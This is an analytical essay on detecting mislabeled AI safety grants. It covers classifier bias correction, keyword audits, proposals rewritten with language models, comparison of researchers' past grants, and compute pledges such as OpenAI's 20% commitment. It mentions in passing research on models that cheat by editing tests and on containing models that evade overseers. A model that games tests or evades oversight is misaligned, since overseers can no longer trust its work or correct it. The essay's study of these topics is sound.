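Suppose an auditor runs a classifier on 400 safety-labeled grants, and it classes 80% of them as safety research. Measured against expert codes, the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The true share is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. So 27% of the grants are mislabeled, compared with 20% in the raw count.

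About 291 of the 400 grants are safety research, and the classifier accepts 276 of them. It also accepts 44 of the 109 mislabeled grants, so it accepts 320 in total, or 80%. The raw count of mislabeled grants therefore misses 44 and wrongly includes 15 that are safety research.

The answer depends heavily on specificity. With the same 80% reported and the same sensitivity, the formula gives:

| Specificity | True safety share | Mislabeled share |
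|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.60 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.70 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 18% |

At a specificity of 0.80 the two kinds of error cancel, and above that the raw count overstates mislabeling. An auditor should therefore measure specificity on mislabeled grants from a safety portfolio, not on the unlabeled grants added for blinding. A classifier will easily reject a plan to predict crop yields, but it may well accept a plan to make a chatbot faster and "more reliable", the sort of project that could end up in a safety portfolio.

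Correcting the estimate also makes it less precise. If the 400 grants are a random sample from a much larger portfolio, the 80% figure has a 95% margin of error of 3.9 points. Dividing by 0.55 raises the margin to about 7 points, so the mislabeled share could be anywhere from 20% to 34%.

That range treats the sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. If the auditor estimated them from 150 safety grants and 50 other grants that experts had coded, the margin of error grows to about 11 points, and the range becomes 16% to 38%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the group of 50. With these estimates of the error rates, running the classifier on a million grants would only reduce the margin to about 8 points.

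Experts who read 200 grants drawn at random from the portfolio could estimate the mislabeled share directly, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The classifier in this example would add nothing to that estimate. An auditor with a few hundred grants should usually just read them. A classifier becomes useful when it is much more accurate than this one, or when the auditor wants to cover tens of thousands of grants or repeat the audit every year.

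These estimates count every grant equally. To estimate the mislabeled share of money instead, the auditor can't rely on a formula based on average error rates, because it won't correct the result if the classifier misjudges one $160 million grant. The auditor can read the largest grants by hand and use the classifier only on the small ones, where a single mistake matters less.

### Two machine audits of climate aid

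Classifiers suit foreign aid because donors report far more projects than anyone could read. In *Consistent and replicable estimation of bilateral climate finance*, Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022) ran a classifier over 2.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2019 and identified 82,023 climate projects worth $80 billion. They concluded that the true amount of climate aid may be much lower than estimates based on the Rio markers, the grades that donors give their own projects.

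Their search began with all aid, so it could find climate projects that donors had not marked. But only about 3% of the projects were classed as climate aid, and when a category is that rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of it false. If a classifier wrongly accepted 1% of the other 2.6 million projects, it would add about 26,000 false ones, equal to nearly a third of the number classed as climate aid. This is less of a problem for an audit of safety-labeled grants because most of them are probably safety research, at least under a broad definition.

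Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2023), in *Estimating Overreporting in the Creditor Reporting System on Climate Adaptation Finance*, came closer to the procedure above. They asked how many projects marked as helping countries adapt to climate change deserved a lower grade than the donor had given. They trained a classifier on 4,757 projects from 2012 that other researchers had regraded by hand from short descriptions. Those researchers coded texts with too little information separately, but argued that these projects could be treated as unrelated to adaptation because the rules require a donor's documents to state the aim.

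The classifier matched the hand grades 90% of the time, but most of the projects were unrelated to adaptation and easy to grade. It recognized only 56% of the projects with the middle grade, for which adaptation was a significant aim but not the main one. Dual-use AI research would probably be similarly hard to classify.

Borst and colleagues then ran the classifier on 46,280 marked projects from five large donors, and it gave 75% of them a lower grade than the donor had. They corrected this figure using better grades for 117 projects, which experts for the aid organization CARE had regraded from detailed project documents. The experts lowered the grade of 22% of those projects, while the classifier lowered the grade of 54%. The corrected estimate of overreporting was 32%, with a 95% interval from 20% to 48%.

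Borst and colleagues in effect multiplied 75% by 0.43, roughly the ratio of the experts' rate to the classifier's in the small set. This large correction is right if the ratio is the same in the full database. To flag 54% of the small set, the classifier must have wrongly flagged about 41% of the projects that weren't overreported, even if it caught every one that was. If its error rates are instead the same in the full database, as the formula in the last section assumes, a reported 75% would mean that at least 58% of projects there were overreported, well above the top of the published interval.

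It isn't clear which assumption is closer to the truth. False alarms may have been more common in the full database, which would make 58% too high. Borst and colleagues acknowledge that their formula rests on simplifications and call for more complex models. An auditor of AI safety grants could largely avoid choosing between the assumptions by having experts code a random sample of the portfolio.

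In the 2022 preprint *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, the classifier agreed with donors more often when descriptions were longer. Japan's descriptions had a median of 78 characters, compared with 315 for the other donors, which may partly explain why its overreporting rate looked high. Typical descriptions also grew by about half between 2010 and 2019, so overreporting could seem to fall just because officials wrote more. An auditor who compares an AI safety funder that publishes one-line summaries with one that publishes full abstracts could likewise mistake a difference in text length for a difference in mislabeling.

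The gap between 22% and 54% also suggests that people who read only short descriptions will judge grants too harshly. CARE's experts may also have applied a more lenient standard, so the difference in documents may not explain the whole gap. To find out how much the documents matter, an auditor could have the same experts code 50 grants from the abstracts and later recode them from the full proposals.

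### Why keywords are a poor substitute

A keyword search is the easiest classifier to run, but it can flag grants that use the keywords in an unrelated context. In October 2024, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, working for Ted Cruz, used keywords to identify 3,483 NSF grants, worth more than $2 billion, that they said promoted left-wing ideology. Cruz released the list in February 2025, and ProPublica found projects on it that had little to do with politics. These included a study of how mint plants evolved, whose summary used the word "diversify" about plants, and a device to stop severe bleeding, whose summary mentioned "victims" and "trauma".

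For *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander read 100 randomly chosen grants from the database. He judged that about 40% fit the label, with a margin of error of about 10 points. One reason for the mislabeling is that NSF asks all applicants to describe how their project will benefit society, and many mention opportunities for women or minorities. A search can then flag a chemistry grant because of one sentence about outreach in its abstract.

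Keywords for AI are less ambiguous, but the matches still need checking. For *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) searched 40,514 announcements of US federal grant programs for terms such as "machine learning". They found 633 matches and kept 407 after reading them. The 36% they discarded included announcements that mentioned AI only in a standard appendix. Some full announcements also mentioned AI when the short summaries and the government's spending records did not, so searching only the summaries would have missed real cases.

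Keywords are even less useful in a portfolio that already carries a safety label. NSF's safe-learning program requires a "Safety Plan" in every proposal, so a search for "safety" would accept them all, good or bad. The search would have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, which makes the denominator of the correction formula 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and no calculation could recover the true share.

### Proposals written with language models

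Applicants can now get a language model to adapt a proposal to a funder's call in minutes. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines NSF and NIH grants for signs of language model use. It covers confidential proposals from two large universities, including rejected ones, and the public abstracts of all awards. To detect model-written text, the researchers compared word frequencies in these documents with those in abstracts from 2021 and in a model's rewrites of the same abstracts. Signs of model use rose sharply from 2023.

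Qian and colleagues found that proposals with more model-written text were closer in content to what the same agency had funded the year before, even when they compared proposals by the same researcher. At NIH, proposals with heavy model use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with light use, but the study found no detectable difference at NSF. These are correlations, so the models may not have caused either pattern.

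To check whether the models had only smoothed the style, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 without changing the science. The rewritten abstracts were about as distinctive as the originals, so researchers who use models may be proposing more conventional projects, which would be redirection rather than relabeling. But the test did not cover the case that matters most to a safety funder, in which an applicant asks a model to make an unrelated project sound like safety research.

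An auditor could test that case by having a model rewrite 50 grants that experts have judged not to be safety research, so that each fits the funder's call but keeps the same methods. If the classifier accepts many more of the rewritten versions than of the originals, its specificity on recent proposals is lower than older tests would show.

Such a drop in specificity could easily look like progress. If the true mislabeled share stays at 27% but better-written proposals lower the classifier's specificity from 0.60 to 0.40, the classifier would accept 85% of the grants instead of 80%. An auditor who still used the old specificity would report that mislabeling had fallen to 17%.

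An auditor should probably also keep the funder's call out of the classifier's instructions. In TASTE, models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they had been written for, despite a rubric instruction not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. A model that checks a grant against the call could make the same mistake and reward an applicant for repeating the funder's phrases.

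Human coders can guard against misleading labels by giving more weight to the planned experiments than to the introduction, because an applicant can add a paragraph about deceptive AI to any project. If the researchers plan to measure only speed and accuracy, and assign no staff time to studying deception, the coders have good reason to reject the safety label.

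## Can a researcher's past grants reveal relabeling?

Comparing a researcher's winning proposal with their grants from before safety funding was available helps an auditor tell relabeling from redirection. If the wording moves toward safety while the methods, data, cited works and collaborators stay the same, only the label has changed. The auditor still has to judge separately whether the new project is safety research, because many people whose work never changed were doing safety research all along.

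### Comparing two grants by the same person

The auditor pairs each grant won under a safety call with the last grant its lead researcher won before the call. For each pair, the auditor measures the change in vocabulary, for example by counting safety terms per 1,000 words. The auditor separately measures changes in the work by comparing which research areas the proposals cite, which datasets and methods they use, what they plan to measure and who takes part. Relabeling is a large change in wording with little change in work, and a single similarity score would mix the two.

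The auditor then repeats the measurements for similar researchers who did not apply, because safety terms have spread through much of machine learning and researchers replace datasets and citations every few years anyway. Calls mostly attract people who already work near the call's topic, so the comparison group should have worked about as close to that topic as the applicants did.

Suppose researchers A and B each won a grant in 2022 to make language models write better code, and each won another in 2025 under a call for AI safety research. All the numbers are invented:

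| Measure | A | B | Similar researchers who did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety terms per 1,000 words, 2022 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety terms per 1,000 words, 2025 | 24 | 22 | 6 |
| 2025 references in research areas cited in 2022 | 85% | 35% | 75% |
| 2025 datasets and tests already used in 2022 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 2025 collaborators kept from 2022 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A's use of safety terms rose by 22 per 1,000 words and B's by 20. The comparison group's rose by 4, so the rise beyond the general trend is 18 for A and 16 for B. By vocabulary alone, A looks slightly more committed to safety.

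The other rows suggest the opposite. Only 15% of A's references are in new areas, compared with 65% of B's and 25% for people who never applied. A still plans to measure how many programming problems the model solves and how fast, whereas B plans to measure how often it passes a test by cheating, for instance by editing the test. So A has relabeled the old project, and B has redirected the work. Collaborators are less informative because a laboratory usually keeps its staff when it takes up a new subject.

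### Measuring the change in wording

Rewording is easiest to isolate when the same grant exists in two versions. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes an analysis of 17,701 grants, including 1,967 that could be compared between 2024 and 2025. Words associated with diversity disappeared from those abstracts at ten times the rate of control words. An auditor of safety grants could also use control words to account for ordinary differences between proposals. Some of the deletions may reflect real cuts, though, since NIH also negotiated the removal of activities from some grants.

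In the larger sample, diversity language fell by 51% between October and November 2024, before the new administration took office. Researchers may have anticipated the change in policy, or the mix of grants may have changed. Researchers can also anticipate a call for safety proposals, so an auditor should check whether the results hold when the "before" grant is an earlier one.

An auditor should not take the list of words from the grants under study. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines how NIH's 2025 reviews affected the official count of minority health research. It mentions a screening list of at least 235 terms, which, according to a lawsuit, NIH built from words common in the grants it had terminated. The study therefore uses the list only to describe events, not to measure the edits. If an auditor took safety terms from the winning proposals, the winners would seem to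 have moved toward safety even if the words were just typical of that year's grants.

Word counts can also miss changes that depend on context. *Science under Threat?* (2026) compared economists at US universities that depend heavily on federal money with those at universities that depend on it less. After 2025, the more dependent group used politically flagged words less in sensitive contexts, but a count that ignored context showed no such drop. In the full papers that used these words most densely, the change was in the same direction as in the abstracts, though most of the estimates were imprecise. An auditor who finds new safety terms in an abstract could likewise check whether the paper's experiments involve them.

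Language models complicate any comparison that spans 2023. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), a summary of the study by Qian and colleagues, reports that applicants quickly split into a group that showed little sign of AI help and a group that relied on it much more. If A started using a chatbot and the comparison researchers did not, some of the difference in wording could come from the chatbot. The auditor can reduce this problem by comparing A with researchers who show similar signs of chatbot use.

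### Unchanged work can be safety research

Suppose a third researcher, C, has the same figures as A. But C's 2022 grant, filed under "software reliability", was about catching programs that cheat on automated tests, and the 2025 grant applies the same methods to language models. C has changed little besides the label, but the new label is accurate.

To avoid accusing C, the auditor has to ask both whether the work meets the stated definition of safety research and whether the work changed.

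| | The work changed | The work stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The content is safety research** | Redirected work (B) | Long-standing safety work under a new name (C) |
| **The content is not safety research** | A move to another non-safety topic | Relabeled work (A) |

The mislabeled share is the whole bottom row. A researcher who switches from code generation to video generation and calls the new work safety has changed topics, but the grant is still mislabeled. An auditor who looked only for change would count this researcher as a success and mistake C for a fraud.

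An auditor who treated all unchanged work as relabeled could greatly overestimate relabeling. Suppose that, out of 100 safety grants, 25 fund work redirected toward safety, 50 fund long-standing safety work, 10 fund moves to topics outside safety, and 15 fund relabeled work. The last two groups are mislabeled, so the mislabeled share is 25%, but only 15% of the grants are relabeled. The auditor would report 65% as relabeled by counting the 50 long-standing safety grants along with the 15 relabeled ones.

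The rows also depend on the definition. Under a broad definition, investigators in NSF's program who continued their earlier work on robots are like C. Under a definition limited to highly capable systems, their projects could fall into the same cell as A's, even if they described their work honestly. An auditor who uses several definitions should fill in the table once for each.

### A real two-by-two from cancer research

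The US National Cancer Institute tried a version of this comparison after asking for proposals on 24 neglected "provocative questions", such as how obesity contributes to cancer risk. The National Cancer Institute's *Analysis of the Focus Shift and Relevance of Grant Applications* (2012) covers all 754 applications from the first round. Software compared each title and abstract with the text of the question, to measure relevance, and with the applicant's own NIH applications from 2007 to 2011, to measure change:

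| | Unlike the applicant's earlier applications | Not shown to be unlike them |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant to the question** | 26 (3.4%) | 588 (78.0%) |
| **Not relevant** | 13 (1.7%) | 127 (16.8%) |

Most people seem to have proposed relevant work similar to their earlier proposals. Hsu, Williams and colleagues (2013) reached the same conclusion in *Piloting an approach to rapid and automated assessment*, the published account of the pilot. They cautioned that the scores depended on the comparison text and could miss subtle scientific differences.

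Relabeled work would be among the 127 applications at the bottom right, but 17% is not an estimate of relabeling. About 19 of the 127 came from the 31 applications to a single question, on predicting who benefits from immunotherapy. That concentration may reflect how well the software matched the question more than it reflects the applicants. Relabeled work could also be among the 588, because an applicant can raise a text-based relevance score by repeating the funder's phrases.

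The software also made change hard to detect. It classed a new application as unchanged if it was similar to even one of the applicant's earlier applications, so people with long records had more chances to match. This rule could partly explain why established investigators had fewer relevant, changed applications than expected. The software also measured distance relative to the most similar earlier application in the whole comparison pool, whoever had written it, and set that distance to zero. A score near zero therefore meant that the applicant's own earlier proposal was about the closest match available, even if the two texts were not nearly identical.

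Experts read 40 of the applications that scored closest to zero. In 30% of them, the applicant had reused background text but planned a significantly different experiment. Others had extended earlier projects, and some had reused the old text. The institute concluded that a close match did not prove reuse. Unlike that 30%, a relabeler is likely to write a new introduction for the old experiments, so an auditor should compare the background and methods sections separately.

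### Would the work have happened anyway?

C deceived nobody, and a funder may have good reasons to support proven safety researchers. But if C would have done the same research with another grant, the new money has little additionality. The work could also look unchanged if C's previous funder had just closed its program, in which case the research might have ended without the new money.

C's history alone can't distinguish these cases. It would be better to compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly lost. Suppose 40 narrow winners publish 120 safety papers and 40 narrow losers publish 90. All of the winners' papers may be safety research, making the mislabeled share zero, but the estimated gain from funding is only 30 papers, or 25% of the winners' output.

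This comparison can still mislead. The losers may have written their 90 papers with money from another safety funder, in which case safety funding as a whole added more than 30 papers. The call may also have drawn the losers into the subject. In the Swedish study by Mancuso and Broström, winners and losers both moved toward the topics of the calls, and differences in how much they published afterward did not explain the result. This shared shift was visible only because the study also included people who never applied.

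### Chinese firms at a tax threshold

The strongest records-based estimate of relabeling comes from corporate tax. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a program that lowered qualifying firms' income tax rate to 15%, compared with a standard rate of 25% from 2008. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development (R&D), set at 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. It also had to meet other requirements, such as employing enough graduates.

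Chen and colleagues studied tax records from 2008 to 2011 for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. Unusually many firms reported R&D just above the minimum that qualified firms of their size for the tax cut, and they did not cluster at the minimums for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms, which had their own low tax rates until 2008, began to cluster at 3%, the minimum for large firms, only after losing those rates. The tax cut was evidently the reason for the clustering. In 2011, it raised reported R&D by an estimated 25% among large firms close enough to the threshold to respond, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

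Clustering alone can't show whether the extra research was real, because a firm just short of the threshold could reach it by hiring another engineer or by reclassifying an office manager. Telling the two apart requires more information, such as third-party records or a model of misreporting, according to the methods paper *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024).

Chen and colleagues used both detailed records and a model. Chinese accounting rules count R&D as an administrative expense, along with items such as office salaries and business travel, but the tax records list R&D separately. A hypothetical large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, R&D of 22 million and other administrative costs of 60 million needs another 8 million of R&D to reach 3% of sales. Its other administrative costs stay at 60 million if it spends an extra 8 million on research, but fall to 52 million if it relabels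 8 million of office salaries as R&D.

The records looked more like the second case. At the threshold, other administrative costs dropped by 0.8% of sales for large firms, 1.3% for medium firms and 1.4% for small ones. For large firms, the drop equaled 26% of the R&D they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms had manipulated their sales figures or shifted other kinds of cost.

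A drop in administrative costs could also mean that firms moved real resources into research, or began to count research they had previously recorded as administration. Firms that chose to qualify may also have differed from those that didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which firms weigh the tax saving against the costs of real research and of relabeling. They fitted the model to the clustering, the drop in administrative costs, and the relationship between R&D and productivity. By their estimate, relabeling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. That figure depends on the model and can't be applied to AI safety grants, which reviewers award project by project.

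### Are there thresholds in AI safety funding?

To use this method, an auditor would need a numerical threshold, many projects or organizations close to it, and a second spending category that shrinks when someone relabels spending. AI safety funding rarely has all three. NSF requires a "Safety Plan" for eligibility, but a proposal either has one or doesn't, so proposals can't cluster just above a minimum. Programs with 11 or 60 grants are also far too small to reveal a pattern like the one among Chinese firms.

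A scale for mixed projects would be more useful. Under NIH's rules for AIDS money, a project just over 75% about AIDS could charge its whole cost to the AIDS budget. If a large safety funder adopted similar rules, an auditor could look for a suspicious number of applicants claiming that their projects were 76% about safety, then check those claims against staff time.

A spending pledge gives a company a threshold to meet. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. A single company can't show clustering, but there is still a second account to compare. If the computing time logged as alignment rose while another team's fell by the same amount, the company would have relabeled the work if the same people kept running the same jobs, and redirected the computing power if the jobs changed too.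 A law requiring every AI company to spend a fixed share of its research budget on safety would be more like the Chinese case.

Outsiders can't see most of these records. For a company, an auditor would need project budgets, staff assignments and computing logs from before and after the pledge. For a university group, the most useful documents would be full proposals with their references, progress reports, payroll records and the lists of other funding that US agencies require from applicants. Those lists could reveal that two funders were paying for the same experiments under different titles.

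### Gaps in the records

Linking grants to people is difficult because many researchers share a name and some change theirs. If an auditor mistakenly gives A the history of a stranger who studied crop diseases, A will seem to have changed subject completely. A's relabeled grant is then counted as non-safety work on a new topic, so the estimate of relabeling falls. The mislabeled share stays the same because it depends only on the content of the new grant. Researcher identifiers such as ORCID help, as do past employers and co-authors. The largest grants are worth checking by hand.

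Many AI safety researchers are too early in their careers to have a past grant. The auditor can use a dissertation or early papers instead, though a student's papers may mostly reflect a supervisor's interests. People with no usable history should have their own category. The National Cancer Institute put them in the "unchanged" column, and its report gives their number as 52 in one place and 139 in another. Leaving them out would raise the share of changed applications from 5.2% to 5.6% or 6.3%, depending on which count is used. The effect could be much larger in a fellowship program where most people are new.

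Rejected applications are the most serious gap. Someone who proposed safety research in 2019, lost, and won with the same idea in 2025 would look like a newcomer attracted by the money. The cancer institute could avoid this error because it had NIH's internal files. It flagged 311 applications as possible reuses of earlier ones, and traced 189 of those (61%) to proposals that NIH had never funded. An outsider with only a list of awards would have missed these links. A safety funder could let an auditor read its rejected applications in confidence, but the auditor would still have to ask applicants for proposals they had sent elsewhere, and a relabeler would have little reason to hand over the original.

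## What distortions does mislabeling cause, and what distortions does auditing cause?

Mislabeled grants make safety budgets look larger than they are, and may take money from research that would do more to reduce risk. The first effect is simple arithmetic, but people have argued for the second more than they have measured it. Auditing also causes distortion, because researchers adapt their proposals to whatever the auditor checks.

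### False totals

Suppose a funder's safety-labeled budget doubles from $50 million to $100 million while the mislabeled share rises from 10% to 40%:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-labeled money | $50 million | $100 million | +100% |
| Mislabeled money | $5 million | $40 million | +700% |
| Money for safety research | $45 million | $60 million | +33% |

The funder could truthfully say it had doubled its safety budget, although spending on actual safety research grew by only a third. Of the extra $50 million, $35 million (70%) went to mislabeled work. A donor deciding whether to add another $50 million should pay more attention to that 70% than to the 40% average, because the next grants will probably resemble the most recent ones.

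The growth rate is wrong only because the mislabeled share changed. If that share had been 40% in both years, real safety spending would have doubled from $30 million to $60 million. The nanotechnology audits were close to this case, since GAO questioned 18% of the projects both times and most of the reported growth held up. Coefficient Giving's commitments are growing much faster, and nobody appears to have checked whether their mislabeled share has changed. Reading 50 randomly chosen grants from each year would detect a jump from 10% to 40% more than 90% of the time, if the readers classified them correctly.

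### Displaced work

When a budget is fixed, each mislabeled grant displaces another project. The displaced projects may well be on the topics that reviewers know least. A reviewer from mainstream machine learning can easily judge a proposal with standard tests and promising early results. A plan to contain a model that tries to evade its overseers is harder to judge and may have no early results. Someone who relabels an existing project can point to years of publications, so relabeled work could win in review even if nobody meant to favor it.

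There is little evidence that mislabeled projects displace good projects on neglected topics. Research on control and scheming makes up only a small part of published safety research, but that could also reflect a shortage of applicants. To show displacement, someone would have to find funding rounds in which reviewers funded mislabeled projects and rejected good ones on neglected topics. Funders could check for such rounds because they have the rejected proposals.

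Mislabeled grants also displace little safety research if the funder has run out of good safety projects. Some NIH institutes stretched the definition of AIDS research because they had to spend their AIDS allocation on something. The best alternative use of that money might have been in another field or a later year.

### Who relies on the label

A label saves people from having to investigate. If 10% of labeled projects are mislabeled, a donor who wants to find ten real safety projects has to read roughly 11, and if 40% are, roughly 17. Students often can't check at all, because they choose a program before they know which project they will work on. In the argument over Anthropic's fellows, one participant wanted applicants told beforehand if some projects would not be about safety, since a fellow might otherwise unexpectedly have to decide whether to refuse one.

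People can also be wrong about their own work. In a discussion of Scholl's post on safetywashing, a policy trainee at the European Parliament described leaving a well-paid job for something that looked like a contribution to AI safety, with only a tenuous idea of how it would help. The trainee thought most people they had spoken to in AI policy were making similar mistakes. This is one person's impression of policy work, but a doctoral student on a safety-labeled grant could easily make the same mistake.

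Donors who stop trusting the "AI safety" label may rely on reputation instead and fund people they already know. That would protect them from some relabeled projects, but unknown researchers with good safety projects would be less likely to get funding. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Pledges met on paper

A government may judge how seriously a company takes safety by the resources it has promised to safety work. The best-known such promise is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems. A new Superalignment team would do the work over four years.

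In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by July 2023, the first reading would give the team 80 unit-years and the second 20. Under the third, the company could have provided almost nothing until July 2026 and still said it was on schedule.

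About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. These sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. It disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarized a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

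If these accounts are right, OpenAI missed its target rather than relabeling other work to meet it. But the vague wording would have made relabeling easy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the *New Yorker* that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and a company could count a lot of product work as "safety-adjacent".

Companies could also fill a quota with operating costs. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If monitoring adds 20 units to every 100 units of ordinary computing, it uses about 17% of the total. A company that counted it could meet most of a 20% safety pledge without doing any research. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has counted it this way, and the monitoring may prevent real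 harm, but a pledge to fund research should exclude it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure covers a single week and measures safety's share of all the company's research, not how much of the work labeled safety is actually about safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can verify such figures.

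*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the ECI, an index of AI capabilities, and higher shares after that. The 25% figure is based partly on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. No company has adopted the proposal. A company that used 6% of its research compute for safety and pledged 25% would have to add 19 percentage points. It could move compute from other research to safety, or relabel dual-use work as safety.

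An economic model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) suggests why that difference matters. For the shares Gan tested, committing a fixed share of compute to safety research before knowing how well it will work does little harm, unless the research also advances capabilities, as dual-use work does. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it's a reason to define safety research before setting a quota for it.

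Donated computing power raises a related problem. Nvidia pledged British researchers computing capacity rather than grants, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. Nvidia could report providing all of that capacity even if researchers used only half.

### The case for loose labels

A loose label can bring people into the field. Suppose a funder with a broad call pays 100 newcomers $500,000 each, and 30 of them redirect their work toward safety. Under a strict call, it would fund only 20, of whom 15 redirect. The mislabeled share is 70% under the broad call and 25% under the strict one, but the broad call produces twice as many safety researchers.

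It also costs $50 million instead of $10 million. The 15 additional researchers cost $40 million, or about $2.7 million each, so the broad call makes sense only if the funder has no better use for the money. The numbers are invented, and the real ones could favor either side. The Swedish study of targeted grants found that even unsuccessful applicants moved toward the topic of the call, which supports a broad call. But British researchers with thematic grants tended to return to their earlier interests when the money ended, so some of the 30 might not stay.

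The other argument is that loose labels protect exploration. The defender of Anthropic's fellows tolerated some off-topic results partly because a few successes can make up for many failures. A funder who required every project to stay on topic might get more cautious proposals and fewer unexpected findings. This argument is stronger for projects that started with a safety aim, and only those projects need protecting.

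### How researchers and companies adapt to audits

If grants depend on a rubric, applicants will write their proposals to satisfy it. Many of the safety abstracts that Silva and Oduro counted name no harm. If a rubric required every proposal to name one, many researchers would add a sentence about catastrophe, and audit results would improve even if the experiments stayed the same.

Strict audits can also discourage dual-use research. Several recent plans to slow AI development would limit how much compute companies spend on capabilities, so they need a definition of capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that holds up even if companies reframe their work to avoid it. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work escape the limit. That preference is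 sensible when the goal is to slow development, but a safety funder who used the same definition would reject much of the research on human feedback, and perhaps some interpretability, because it also helps to build better products.

Measuring safety research by compute undercounts theoretical work. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little compute as negligible, since it would hardly affect a limit on compute. But if a company promised a share of its compute to safety, it would get almost no credit for hiring mathematicians to study how an ideal agent would reason. It could get closer to its target by running a large, unhelpful experiment.

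Whoever writes the definition also gains influence over where money goes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out an agenda meant to inform research funding. This edition makes societal resilience a fourth main area of safety research, on the grounds that efforts to prevent harm have not stopped misuse from growing. The new area includes screening orders for synthetic DNA. The OpenAI Foundation's spending on protective equipment and indoor air cleaning might also fit there, although it falls outside narrower definitions. An auditor who switched to the Singapore list could therefore report a lower mislabeled share for the Foundation even if its grants had not changed.

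The change may well be justified. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, so no single company or government controlled the list. But the contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, companies that have an interest in what counts as safety. An auditor who uses several definitions reduces the influence of each one.

### X-risk sheets

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that researchers fill out an "X-risk sheet", a questionnaire about how their own papers reduce existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning risk that could permanently limit humanity's potential. Researchers would also use the sheet to show that they are not just advancing capabilities.

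Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against requiring every project to prevent a specific failure directly, because accidents in complex systems usually have several interacting causes. Research can help indirectly, such as by making safety features cheaper so that more designers include them. A better detector of unusual behavior might give fewer false alarms, so operators don't learn to ignore it. This is a fair point about safety, but accepting indirect benefits makes the form easier to fill in for almost any project.

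A commenter on LessWrong predicted that frequent use of forms such as X-risk sheets would mostly increase safetywashing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something. The commenter remembered safety questionnaires from psychology classes, which most students filled in just before the deadline, bending their answers to fit their existing plans. One completed X-risk sheet, for a paper on forecasting, argued that better forecasts could improve political leaders' decisions about AI. The commenter thought nearly any AI paper could claim to reduce existential risk with an argument that abstract. The commenter had spent two years building a platform for forecasts about AI, then stopped because the work didn't seem to matter much for alignment.

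An employee of Hendrycks replied that people already exploit vague claims in blog posts and conversation, where they can tell each audience something different. A written sheet gives critics a fixed claim to attack, as the commenter had just shown. The employee would require sheets only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or whose authors want safety funding, so that other researchers would have no new reason to mention safety.

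That limit would stop the form from spreading safety language across the whole field. It would not help much with people seeking safety money, who have the strongest reason to invent a story. The employee agreed that no form can help if funders just check that applicants have filled in the boxes. Neither side had data, but a funder could get some by requiring the form from a random half of its applicants. Experts who hadn't seen the forms could then compare the share of mislabeled grants in each half.

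### Comparing remedies

| Remedy | Cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration, such as an X-risk sheet | Low for the funder, high for applicants | Write a plausible story |
| Random expert audits | Moderate | Add a small safety experiment to an unrelated project |
| Judging outputs instead of proposals | Moderate, and the results come late | Publish the safety results and hold back the rest |
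| Publishing full grant texts | Low | Imitate earlier winners |

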